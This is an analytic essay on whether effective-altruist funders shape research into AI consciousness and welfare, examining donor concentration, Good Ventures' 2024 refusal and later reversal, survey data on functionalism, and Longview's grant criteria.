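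Macroscopic also invested in two early funding rounds of Anthropic, the AI company with the best-known programme on the welfare of its own models. If it still holds those shares, it has a conventional conflict of interest, because it has a financial stake in a company whose systems the field studies. This conflict would exist even if Macroscopic had no connection with effective altruism. It is unclear which findings would benefit such an investor. A finding that Anthropic's models were moral patients might draw attention to the company's welfare work, but it could also restrict what the company may do with them.

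It is doubtful whether the Navigation Fund counts as an effective-altruist donor. Another wiki entry, *The Navigation Fund*, describes it as a private foundation that is financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and gives to "effective charities". The fund says it looks for areas where additional resources will have an "outsized impact". Washington Square News (2024), NYU's student newspaper, reported that it supports AI safety and animal welfare. This resembles effective altruism, but the fund also supports criminal justice work, and many philanthropists want their money to achieve more. An interest in AI safety and animals is also not the same as a stated commitment to the movement.

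The Navigation Fund's share of the consortium's work later passed to the Astera Institute, which looks even less like an EA organisation. Astera works on open science and neuroscience, and its partners include the US National Science Foundation. But the transfer did not add an independent donor, because McCaleb backs both institutions. Astera lists him as a co-founder with the scientist Seemay Chou, who also chairs The Navigation Fund.

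Based on the published sums, premise 1 depends largely on how this one donor is classified. The Navigation Fund gave $5 million of the $6.8 million. If it counts as EA-aligned, practically all of the listed money does. If it doesn't, the EA-aligned share falls to about 26%, and the premise fails on this measure. A critic who wants to include McCaleb therefore needs evidence about how his foundation chooses grants, because the overlap in causes isn't enough.

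Longview coordinated the consortium's funding call. If its staff did most of the choosing, the grants count as EA-aligned even where the money came from McCaleb, a donor outside the movement. The NYU endowment came directly from the two foundations, and nothing on record shows that Longview played a similar role there.

The answer also depends on how widely the field is defined. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. If even a tenth of that counted as digital minds research, it would be much larger than any grant in the table. But the programme studies brains, and it also covers cognition and intelligent behaviour. Premise 1 is more plausible for research on whether AI systems matter morally than for consciousness science as a whole, which has other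 funders.

### Measuring concentration

A list of donors does not show how unequal their shares are. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the donors' shares of the money, written as fractions that add up to 1, the index is

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

The index equals the chance that two dollars drawn at random from the field (putting the first one back before drawing the second) came from the same donor. It is 1 when a single donor pays for everything and 1/*n* when *n* donors give equal amounts. Squaring each donor's share gives large donors more weight, so adding a dozen very small foundations hardly changes the result.

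Suppose three donors supply 50%, 30% and 20% of a field's money. Squaring the shares and adding them gives an index of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives about 2.6, so the field is as concentrated as one with between two and three equal donors. But if the three donors decide jointly, an applicant faces a single decision, so the index should treat them as one donor with a 100% share, which raises it to 1.0. If only the two largest decide together, the shares are 80% and 20% and the index is 0.68.

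A joint call such as Longview's makes it hard to count decision-makers. Three funders invited applications under one name, and without knowing who could approve a grant alone, nobody can say whether to count them as one funder or three. The donors evidently kept some independence, since Longview told fellowship applicants that extra resources would be at the "donors' discretion". For applicants, a joint call saves writing three proposals, but it may also mean that one negative review rules them out with all three funders.

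The index is about 0.58 for the published sums if Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy are counted as one donor, and most of that comes from The Navigation Fund's endowment gift. The figure is uncertain partly because the donors of Eleos's $762,000 are undisclosed. It would be 0.61 if The Navigation Fund had given all of that money, and 0.47 if many small donors had. The unknown totals of Longview's two calls could change it further. The field's funding looks highly concentrated on the available record, but the index is not reliable to two decimal places and does not measure what the donors believe.

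### Good Ventures declines in 2024

A more direct test of dependence is what happens when a major donor refuses to pay. Good Ventures refused in June 2024, when it decided not to enter new causes. It said that rapid expansion had stretched it "too thin" and that it wanted to focus on work where its leaders felt "more bought in". It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of its grantees' work.

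Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that one area Good Ventures did not plan to fund was research on the possible moral patienthood of digital minds. His staff had been interested in funding it, and he invited other donors to get in touch. This was formally a decision not to enter a field, although Good Ventures had already paid for research on the subject in Montreal.

Moskovitz gave his reasons in the public discussion that followed. He said money was less scarce than energy, attention and political influence, which each unusual cause drew on because he would have to defend it. He was already fully occupied with AI safety. He also thought digital minds research could harm that work by encouraging people to think the danger came from machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. In his view, AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

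He placed digital minds "within the circle of moral concern", thought the field needed little money at that stage, and hoped another funder would both pay for it and help explain it to the public. When people summarised his position as fear of bad publicity, he objected that this left out the other drawbacks, and he took back his agreement with one such summary.

Some effective altruists found the appeal to limited attention unconvincing. One asked why digital minds should require more of it than technical AI safety, which is also a complicated subject. Moskovitz answered in general terms that a cause takes him more effort when he lacks conviction about it. That makes sense as an account of his own time, but he also concedes part of the objection, since the subject took more effort partly because he was not convinced enough to want to defend it.

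Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, doubted that research on digital minds would cause much embarrassment. He said that a movement unwilling to ask whether the minds it hopes to control have moral value had "pretty seriously lost its path". He also argued that unconventional research had drawn other rich donors to the movement, including McCaleb and Tallinn, so dropping it would eventually reduce the money available. Habryka had a stake in the dispute because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding part of his organisation's work. When Moskovitz asked him how past grants had brought in these donors, Habryka gave examples of research that he believed had attracted them. His account is plausible, but he is inferring other people's motives.

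The disagreement about publicity is easier to judge in 2026. One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press was about areas that Good Ventures would keep funding. Another said that even his highly educated friends thought it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems, and that a hostile journalist could easily make it look absurd. The memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026, with its complaint about "possible machine minds over Americans", is close to what the second participant feared, but the administration's main target was AI safety, the cause Moskovitz had wanted to save his attention for. The movement came under political attack even though Moskovitz stayed out of digital minds, though the attack might have been worse if he had funded that work throughout.

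Others had doubts about the research itself. One participant thought that most of it could wait until after AGI arrives, when people would have much better tools for it. Another replied that someone could once have said the same about farmed animals, and that factory farming became much harder to undo after millions of people had come to rely on cheap meat. The reply is strongest if AI systems become widely used before anyone has settled whether they matter, because by then companies and customers would have a lot to lose.

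Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to support digital minds research, but the donor whose money they helped direct refused, even though he agreed the work was valuable. His reasons had little to do with whether an AI system could be conscious. The episode fits badly with any version of the charge in which a rich donor pushes the subject on researchers. It is some evidence of a donor's power over a research agenda, since a field can lose money for reasons unconnected with its merits. But it is poor evidence of ideological capture, because a shared moral outlook should have led him to fund the research.

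### Who paid while Good Ventures stayed out

The field kept growing after Good Ventures declined to fund it, so it did not depend entirely on that one donor. Eleos took in more than twice what it spent in 2024, and the field's first large funding call opened in May 2025, less than a year after the refusal. Macroscopic Ventures, The Navigation Fund and Longview took the subject on, as Moskovitz had said he hoped other donors would.

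The NYU endowment is often the largest sum in accounts of this period. The two foundations made their gifts in May 2024, a month before Good Ventures announced its refusal, so they were not responding to it. They had become interested in the subject on their own, which suggests that the field already had more than one possible source of money. The consortium came later, and its funders had time to consider the gap Good Ventures left, but nobody has shown that they would have given less if Good Ventures had stayed.

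The test is also weaker than a sudden withdrawal of funding would have been. Good Ventures refused to start a new programme, so no established group of digital minds researchers is known to have suddenly lost its salaries. Work that never started because of the refusal would not appear in a grant database. Longview's $2.5 million of unfunded proposals gives some idea of what another donor could have supported in 2025, but not of what Good Ventures would have chosen or how much it would have paid.

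The field could manage for a while without Good Ventures, but that does not show that it could manage without effective altruists altogether. There is good evidence that two of the three consortium partners, Longview and Macroscopic, are EA-aligned, while the third partner's alignment is uncertain. We could see the field manage without EA donors only if a donor with a different outlook replaced them all.

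Open Philanthropy was in a weaker position than the researchers. Berger called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, and said his staff would be more constrained in what they could recommend. Habryka argued that the staff could no longer fund what they considered most cost-effective. Moskovitz replied that this was true only because they had no other donor to refer the grants to. He said his apparent power came from the lack of alternatives, not from formal control, and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

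Moskovitz recalled thinking that the movement was gaining a second major source of money when FTX appeared. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange's founder, gave heavily to EA causes before FTX collapsed in 2022. Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the later concentration of funding, saying that it had discouraged him from working on projects meant to bring in other donors. Another participant thought it reasonable for Open Philanthropy to leave those projects to Tallinn, who was already paying for one of them. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost but did not settle that dispute.

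One participant suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent grantmaker and let it take the blame for unusual choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible. His example was Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. People in the city blamed Moskovitz for supporting Boudin because he had given money in 2019 to a group that later backed Boudin. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. If donors generally think this way, they will keep control of their grants even when they want a field to have more independent funders. The NYU endowment shows that at least two donors were willing to give up some of that control.

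### The reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to funding the digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy's staff were still deciding which programme would handle the grants and whether to invite applications. They played down the change because they were by then working with more donors and expected to find money for the best projects whether or not Good Ventures wanted to fund them.

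Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the reversal. The timing suggests that Good Ventures may have followed the field. By October, Anthropic had hired a researcher to work on AI welfare, and other donors had already run the consortium's call. The Digital Minds Newsletter describes 2025 as the year when a growing number of researchers, companies and philanthropists began to take the subject seriously. A donor worried about defending a strange cause alone had less reason to worry once others were defending it too. Moskovitz could equally have changed his mind about the research, or found more time.

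The funding after the reversal is less clear. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November, and the newsletter's review of the year said only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to funding digital minds work. No later grant for this work has a verified amount, so the table has no entry for Coefficient Giving after the reversal. Its grants could be missing from the public record or filed again under AI safety or farm animal welfare.

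## What the donors and researchers assume in common

Premise 2 holds that the EA-aligned funders share a worldview. Donors and researchers repeatedly make four assumptions in their writing about digital minds. They assume that computational functionalism is a reasonable starting point, that a being's moral standing depends on whether it can feel or act rather than on its species, that a small probability can justify action when many beings could be affected, and that advanced AI will arrive soon. This agreement matters to the charge only if other people disagree, because donors who shared the views of most philosophers and scientists would probably fund much the same work as anyone else.

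### Functionalism as a working assumption

The fullest statement of these assumptions by anyone at a funder is in Muehlhauser's (2017) *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, a study of about 140,000 words that he wrote to inform Open Philanthropy's giving. Muehlhauser is "quite confident" that functionalism is true, but he also calls his assumptions "highly debatable" and does not defend them at length. He warns that he is not a specialist and that Open Philanthropy does not necessarily share his judgements.

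In that study, Muehlhauser mainly wanted to know which animals are conscious. He concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be, and he thought that assuming functionalism probably made little difference to these answers. The assumption matters much more for chatbots than for animals, because chatbots lack the living tissue that consciousness may require if functionalism is false.

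Functionalists in the movement can also disagree about machines. Open Philanthropy published notes on a conversation between Muehlhauser and Brian Tomasik, who then worked at a small institute concerned with reducing suffering. Both accepted functionalism and physicalism, the view that physical processes fully explain consciousness. But Tomasik defended a form of panpsychism, which holds that consciousness exists throughout nature, while Muehlhauser doubts that a chess-playing computer has any experience.

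Longview's grantmaker wrote in its 2025 announcement that fundamental questions remained unanswered, and that he was most excited about projects that look good under a variety of worldviews. The announcement does not commit the adviser to functionalism. To fund research on whether AI systems are sentient, a donor only has to think that they might be.

Researchers often adopt functionalism for the sake of argument, as Butlin, Long and their co-authors did in 2023. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) quotes their conclusion that conscious AI could realistically be built in the near term "if computational functionalism is true". A biological naturalist could accept that conclusion without believing that conscious AI is possible. But the quotation appears in a survey of expert opinion that describes some researchers as holding "positive views" about AI consciousness,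 so a reader could easily overlook the condition and count the quotation as support for those views.

*Everything and nothing is conscious*, a paper on default assumptions in consciousness science, distinguishes an "actual hypothesis", which best reflects the evidence, from a "working hypothesis", which best helps research progress. The two can differ, but researchers who promote a working hypothesis they would not defend on the evidence may confuse people about the state of the field.

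Some effective altruists think their own movement has been careless about AI consciousness. One essayist complains on the movement's forum that prominent longtermists treat it as an abstract curiosity. The essayist imagines that by the year 7022 humanity has willingly replaced itself with trillions of happy simulated minds, and argues that if those simulations have no experience, humanity will have destroyed itself by mistake.

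Three surveys indicate how common functionalism is elsewhere. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports an online survey of academic philosophers from late 2020. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to researchers whose addresses had appeared in neuroscience journals over ten years. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports a survey of people at two conferences in 2025, one on infant consciousness and the other the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness.

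| Survey | People invited | Answers | Support for functionalism | Think some future AI systems conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourget and Chalmers | 7,685 philosophers | 1,785 (23%) | 33% | 39% (27% reject this) |
| Navarro-Peña and colleagues | About 228,000 neuroscientists, after bounced emails | 3,164 (1.4%), of which 2,657 usable | 35% | Not reported |
| Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers | 1,135 people registered for the conferences | 247 (22%) | 19% | 39% |

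The three figures for functionalism do not measure quite the same thing. Bourget and Chalmers counted philosophers who accept functionalism or lean towards it, and found it was the most popular view, ahead of dualism at 22%. About 1,000 people answered, many of whom had volunteered for extra questions. Navarro-Peña and colleagues asked whether a human being is "a set of functions that could be implemented in different physical substrates". Someone could reject that as a description of people and still think a machine could be conscious. With so few replies, the Navarro-Peña sample may also lean towards neuroscientists who enjoy philosophy.

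Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked people to tick the theories of consciousness they found most promising, and allowed several choices. 39% ticked global workspace theory and 33% ticked biological theories. Only 19% ticked "functionalist", but this probably understates support for functionalism in the broad sense, because many functionalists favour global workspace theory.

Functionalism is therefore an ordinary view, and perhaps the leading one among philosophers, but a funder who picked researchers at random from any of these groups would probably find that most do not endorse it. People who follow AI may not realise this. Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus what share of philosophers would attribute consciousness to future AI systems. The 59 forecasters expected about 53%, but the actual figure was 39%. The group was small, but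 a donor who made the same mistake would overestimate how many philosophers agree with him.

### Moral standing that does not depend on species

Muehlhauser's report begins with the aspiration "to extend empathy to every being that warrants moral concern". His list of proposed criteria for being a moral patient includes consciousness, sentience, agency, simpler abilities such as learning and memory, and membership of a group such as the human species, but he investigates only consciousness.

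Muehlhauser started with consciousness partly because of Open Philanthropy's mission to do as much good as possible. He noted that consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, fit most easily with that mission, and he had the impression that consequentialists were especially likely to treat consciousness as the test of moral status. He also thought it was perhaps the most widely accepted criterion, and it was the one he felt surest about. A critic can fairly cite this as an example of a mission shaping an inquiry, but a philosopher with no connection to the movement might well have started in the same place.

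People who agree that species does not matter can still disagree about what moral standing requires. The *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close links to effective altruism, contrasts two views. If moral standing requires consciousness, it is doubtful that any existing AI system has moral standing. If a thin kind of desire is enough, one that an unconscious system could have, some existing systems may already be moral patients. So a donor who rejects functionalism about consciousness could still fund this research because she accepts Long and colleagues' parallel argument from agency.

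Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers two questions that bear on whether species matters. In environmental ethics, 51% favoured a non-anthropocentric view, which does not put humans at the centre, and 42% an anthropocentric one. On diet, 45% thought that eating meat was ordinarily wrong and 48% thought it permissible. Neither question is a direct test, since a meat-eater can agree that pigs count morally, but the answers show that concern for other species is normal in philosophy.

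Extending that concern to machines seems less natural. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Even when people imagined an AI system that definitely had subjective experience, they supported protecting it much less than animals or the environment, and their support was closer to what they gave to protecting businesses. Both groups were divided on whether anyone should protect such a system's welfare for its own sake. Many people apparently care what a being is as well as whether it feels anything. On this point, the donors and digital minds researchers are closer to academic philosophy than to the public.

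### Small probabilities and large numbers

Muehlhauser restated Open Philanthropy's test of importance as how many moral patients a problem affects and how much a donor could benefit them. A donor who isn't sure which beings are moral patients can weight each group's numbers by the probability that its members are, but Muehlhauser called his own probabilities "made-up" and said it wasn't clear what anyone should do based on them.

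Longview's grantmaker worried in 2025 that society might be about to create a large number of systems whose nature is unclear. He described a "hits-based approach" in which Longview would try many promising projects and see which succeeded. That approach is a bet on small chances of large gains, and Long and colleagues' call for precautions rests on a similar willingness to act on a chance that may be small.

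An invented example shows how much the multiplication can do. Suppose a donor with a million dollars to give thinks that functionalism has only a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, she thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI system will be conscious. If it is false, she thinks there is no chance. The probability that these systems are moral patients is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. A company is going to run ten billion of them, and her million dollars would pay for research with one chance in a thousand of persuading the company to treat them better. The expected number of moral patients she would help is

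10,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 100,000.

Her alternative is a campaign that would certainly improve the lives of 100,000 hens. She is 90% sure that hens are moral patients, so the expected number of moral patients helped is 90,000. If each being would gain the same amount, the research on AI has the higher expected value, even though she thinks that functionalism is probably false and that the research will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the company ran a hundred billion systems, this would hold even if functionalism had only a 1% chance of being true.

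Suppose a second donor agrees with her about all these numbers but ignores any benefit with a probability below one in 10,000. The AI research has a 0.01 × 0.001 chance of helping any moral patient, which is one in 100,000, so he gives to the hens. The two donors agree about functionalism and disagree only about how to treat very small probabilities.

The least supported figure is the one-in-a-thousand chance that the research would help. If the research were just as likely to make the company treat its systems worse by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero. A large number of systems therefore can't justify a project when nobody knows whether it would do good or harm.

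A milder form of caution is common outside the movement. Long and colleagues and Longview's grantmaker both quote Anil Seth's advice not to dismiss conscious AI, but people can follow that advice without multiplying the probability of a danger by the number of beings it could affect. A government might pay for some research into an unlikely danger without using that calculation to rank it above other dangers.

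Most people seem to want much more certainty before they act for an AI system's sake. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would have to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 65% among AI researchers and 67% among the public. Someone with that threshold would give no moral consideration to a system with a 1% chance of being conscious. That threshold is for moral consideration, though, and the same person could set a much lower one for funding research into whether the system is conscious.

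Most philosophers do not favour consequentialism, the ethical theory that fits most easily with this kind of arithmetic. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 31% accepted or leaned towards it, and 21% favoured it and no other theory. This is only indirect evidence of what philosophers think of the arithmetic, because a consequentialist can refuse to act on tiny probabilities, and people with other ethical theories still compare expected benefits when they give to charity.

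### Advanced AI arriving soon

Muehlhauser's 2017 report does not depend on any forecast about AI, but by 2025 timing had become part of the case for funding. Longview's grantmaker wrote that experts increasingly regarded near-term AI sentience as a real possibility, and Long and colleagues included a forecast for the next decade or so in their factual premise.

A weaker forecast can still make the subject urgent. *AI and Consciousness* predicts only that companies will have made thousands or millions of "disputably conscious" systems before anyone can settle whether they are conscious. This prediction assumes that AI will become lifelike faster than the science of consciousness improves, and many people who reject functionalism could accept that assumption.

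Dreksler and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether outsiders share the expectation. They surveyed the US public and AI researchers who had published in leading machine learning venues in 2022. The researchers' invitation did not mention consciousness, which should have made the survey less likely to attract people with strong views about it, but only 6.2% of those who received it took part. The public sample came from Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants, and matched the US population by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

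AI researchers gave a median 1% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The median chance that no AI system would ever have it was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. Long and colleagues need only a non-negligible possibility, and 25% within ten years is well above that, so on this measure their view of the timing looks unremarkable.

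The public's answers deserve less trust than those figures suggest. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola, who also worked on the Dreksler survey, said that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. That is hard to reconcile with a median forecast of 60% by 2100. The two surveys used different questions, and most respondents had probably never thought about the subject. Dreksler and colleagues' definition covered perceiving as well as feeling, and they warn that people may be more sceptical when a question emphasises pleasure and pain. People with no opinion may also choose answers near the middle of a scale from 0 to 100. Dreksler and colleagues think their forecasts are more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology.

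The people who run these surveys are less independent of the field than their respondents. David Chalmers is an author of the survey of philosophers, the conference survey and the Dreksler survey. He is also on the faculty of the NYU centre, co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, and gave Muehlhauser feedback on his draft. Jeff Sebo, who directs the NYU centre, is also an author of the Dreksler survey. Nothing suggests that they influenced the answers. A group at the University of Navarra in Spain ran the neuroscience survey without them and found about the same level of support for functionalism as the survey of philosophers did. Still, insiders collected a good deal of the evidence available to a critic who wants an outside view of the field.

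### Disagreement inside effective altruism

Effective altruists disagree about how much AI welfare should matter to them. In 2024 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether it should be a priority for the movement. The organisers defined a priority as receiving at least 5% of the movement's unrestricted money and talent. One critic calculated that this would take about $49 million a year, nearly as much as the movement had spent on animal welfare in 2023. At the critic's estimate of roughly $5,000 to save a life with bed nets, the same money would save nearly 10,000 people a year.

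The critic mainly objected that contributors wrote that AI systems *could* soon have an outsized impact, or that most future minds *may* be digital, and then went straight to the implications. The critic wanted reasons to think that these things would happen, and compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify believing in God. The critic also doubted that digital beings with full agency and self-awareness would arrive within a decade, and had considered arguing that current chatbots are only "counterfeit people", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

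Other participants challenged parts of the critic's argument. The critic had estimated that 5% of the available talent was about 450 people, counting everyone who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. A participant with survey data replied that most of them do not work for the movement, and that 5% of those who do would be about 67. Another, who thought AI welfare important, agreed that the field had neither the people nor the strategy to absorb $50 million a year and said that so much money could easily make things worse. He still thought a problem that might be so large deserved attention, and pointed out that the case for AI safety also rests on events nobody can describe in detail. The critic did not object to smaller grants and was happy for the movement to fund Sebo and Robert Long.

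A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which had helped pay for the workshops behind the 2023 consciousness report, was more enthusiastic about the subject but also urged patience. He complained that he could not remember meeting a young effective altruist who was seriously considering a career in it, and he feared that companies would have commercial reasons to ignore an AI system that said it disliked its work. But he did not want the whole movement to enter the field at once, because nobody had projects ready for newcomers to join. He hoped for a research agenda first, and was most interested in people who knew both the theories of consciousness and machine learning.

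One person who answered the grantmaker thought the subject could wait for more capable AI, as did a participant in Moskovitz's discussion. This person added that there will be far fewer AI systems in the near future than in the distant future. The grantmaker replied with the same comparison to farmed animals that came up in Moskovitz's discussion. Both expected advanced AI, but they drew opposite conclusions about what to fund now.

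These disputes, and Good Ventures' refusal to fund the subject in 2024, weaken the idea that a shared outlook determines where the money goes. But the disputes also show a shared habit of comparing causes in terms of money. The critic of the debate week compared costs per life saved and dollars per cause. A participant who disagreed with other parts of the debate was surprised that nobody had tried to estimate how much suffering a dollar spent on AI welfare would prevent compared with a dollar spent on factory farming. Someone who thought such comparisons were the wrong way to decide what to study would have had trouble joining in.

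### Which assumptions are distinctive

Functionalism and moral concern for nonhumans are both too common among philosophers to distinguish a movement. Many AI researchers with no known connection to effective altruism expect conscious AI this century. The distinctive assumption seems to be that causes should be ranked by multiplying very small probabilities by very large numbers. None of the surveys asked about this directly, so this is a judgement based on how donors and effective altruists argue. Some of them reject this way of ranking causes.

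The combination of assumptions is also rarer than any one of them. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 33% of philosophers supported functionalism and 31% supported consequentialism. If the two views were unrelated, about 10% would hold both, and fewer still would also be willing to act on long odds and expect advanced AI soon. The views may well be correlated, so the true figure could be higher, but a field whose donors mostly hold all four would still be unusual.

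Premise 2 is therefore true of many of these donors in a limited sense, since they share a method for choosing causes more clearly than they share a theory of mind. That method leads them to favour questions about how many AI systems could be moral patients and what a donor could do for them, which gives some support to the charge of agenda capture. It gives much less support to the claim that donors want functionalist answers, because the donor in the example would fund the research even while believing that functionalism is probably false.

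## How grants can steer people, questions and careers

Premise 3 holds that EA-aligned funders use their money to select people and questions that fit their worldview. A funder can do this by choosing whom or what to pay for, by training the people who later apply, or by being so important that researchers avoid offending it. Calls for applications show a good deal about which people and questions funders choose. Programme announcements and staff pages give less complete evidence about careers. Fear of offending a funder leaves almost no record, because researchers who decide to keep quiet publish nothing.

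### The people Longview looks for

Very few people decide who gets this money. Zach Freitas-Groff, who leads Longview's work on digital minds, described himself in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* as "one of a few grantmakers" on the subject. He is an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science, and he saw no particular reason why he should have the job. He counted only a few dozen people working full time on these questions. In a field that small, one grantmaker's idea of a good applicant can noticeably change who works in it.

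In its 2025 call for applied work, Longview Philanthropy wrote that ideal applicants would understand how digital sentience interacts with existential risk from AI (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) and be "committed to high-impact work of plausible practical relevance". Longview repeated the sentence in its call for research fellows and in its *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, which offered people money to move into the field. In 2026 it kept the criterion in all three tracks, but changed "existential" to "catastrophic" for applied work.

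The criterion requires understanding, not agreement, for a practical reason. Protecting AI systems could make them harder to control. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* describes a LessWrong argument that people who granted AI systems' requests for memory and privacy would give up the tools they need to control those systems. A funder could reasonably want its grantees to know about that conflict, whichever side they take.

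Even so, the criterion probably favours people from one community. A neuroscientist who has spent ten years studying anaesthesia may know far more about consciousness than a recent graduate of an AI safety programme, but may never have read about existential risk. She could learn in a few weeks what the graduate already knows. Someone who regards talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, as Crary does, could explain the interaction accurately and still look like a poor fit. This is a mild form of selection by worldview. The evidence for premise 3 would be stronger if applicants like these had applied and been rejected. Longview Philanthropy offers to share information about its grantees on request, so a critic could ask how many of them came from outside effective altruism and AI safety.

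Longview Philanthropy's research fellowships leave fellows fairly free once chosen. Longview describes the money as flexible support for a researcher and asks about research plans only to judge the applicant. A fellow who changed her mind about functionalism halfway through would break no condition in the call for applications. Longview still keeps some control. It may require a fellow to accept a placement at an institution it suggests, and it funds the second year only if she still meets the programme's requirements.

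A new clause in Longview's 2026 career fellowships gives priority to people who could not easily do the work without its money, or whose existing funding restricts what they can do. This is ordinary effective altruist reasoning, because a grant achieves more if the work would not have happened anyway. But the first criterion also means choosing applicants with few alternatives, who have the most to lose by displeasing Longview. The second could instead free researchers from another funder's control.

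### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Longview rewrote much of its call between the two years. The table compares the clauses that matter most for premise 3.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI risk | "Existential" risk in all three tracks | "Existential" for fellowships, "catastrophic" for applied work |
| Preferred attitude | Sensible work over advocacy for one viewpoint | Rigorous, open-minded work over advocacy for one viewpoint |
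| False attribution of moral status | No warning | A source of economic and psychological harm to humans |
| Research fellowships | Mainly technical fields, with exceptional legal scholars and social scientists considered | Technical fields, law, medicine and applied social science |
| Philosophy | No separate note | Lower priority for purely theoretical philosophy of mind |
| Governance examples | Include economic or political rights | Omit those rights, add duties to uphold the law |
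| Neglected perspectives | No separate invitation | Religious thinkers and a wider range of countries and cultures |

Longview Philanthropy had already expressed much the same preference for open-minded work in 2025, but its warning about false attribution was new. That year it explained its interest by saying that AI models might soon be sentient and that it wanted digital beings, if they exist, to flourish rather than suffer. It also wanted to help organisations in the field explain their ideas to decision makers and the public, which an applicant could easily have read as a request for advocacy. By 2026 it wanted public discussion to avoid both denial of future evidence and "overzealous sympathy" for AI models.

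Longview's example of too much sympathy is sympathy that blocks steps to reduce risk. So even the request for balance reflects a concern with AI risk that many effective altruists share. But a researcher who thinks AI welfare is a mistake could now quote the call to support her application, which she could hardly have done the year before.

The removal of economic and political rights from the governance examples is harder to interpret. Longview gave no reason, and the list is only illustrative, so applicants may still propose work on those rights. But a funder trying to win rights for machines would probably have kept the rights on the list and dropped the duties.

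The invitation to religious thinkers could bring in people who reject the field's usual assumptions. In his 2026 encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV denies that AI systems have experiences or feel joy or pain, according to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues. In June the NYU centre and Eleos held a discussion of the encyclical with two Catholic philosophers. One of them, Brian Cutter, has argued that a sufficiently human-like machine could be a fitting recipient for a soul, so religious scholars will not all be sceptics. The invitation is evidence against a closed agenda, but a list of funded religious scholars would be stronger evidence.

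### Which questions get money

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy gave prospective research fellows nine example topics, which leaned towards computation. The first was "computational correlates of consciousness", patterns of computation that would accompany conscious experience much as certain patterns of brain activity do in humans. The next four were about similar correlates of good and bad experiences, or about measuring consciousness and such experiences in computational systems. None was about what living tissue might contribute to consciousness.

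A biological naturalist could still look for computational correlates of consciousness in brains while denying that the same computations would make a chip conscious. The difficulty comes when someone uses those correlates to measure consciousness in a chatbot. Chalmers thinks they are the natural framework for studying machine consciousness, but Will and colleagues report his caution that a correlate general enough to cover every system would be much more speculative than what scientists know about humans. Sceptics can therefore take part in this research, but most of the suggested topics are framed in their opponents' terms.

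Longview Philanthropy's 2026 note on philosophy could matter more. Longview says it is most excited about philosophical work on live strategic questions, on what makes an experience good or bad, and on how society should respond to AI. It is less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind that does not connect to these topics. The question of whether computation is enough for consciousness belongs to that branch of philosophy, and nearly everything else in digital minds research depends on the answer. An applicant could argue that the question is also strategic, because much work on AI welfare is unnecessary if the answer is no, but someone proposing to test a chatbot's introspection would not have to make such an argument.

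The note follows from doubts that Freitas-Groff expressed in 2025. He wrote that until recently he had thought there was little to do besides some philosophy of mind and perhaps ethics, and he was not sure that either would make much progress. He welcomed methods that might avoid taking a stand on a particular theory of consciousness, such as research on whether AI models can report their own internal states. A funder with no link to effective altruism might share this preference for tractable work.

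But research on self-reports only postpones the dispute. Suppose researchers confirm that a model accurately reports one of its internal states. A functionalist may count this as some evidence of experience. A biological naturalist will reply that a thermometer also reports its internal state accurately. They still disagree about what the result means, and the philosophers who might help have lower priority for funding.

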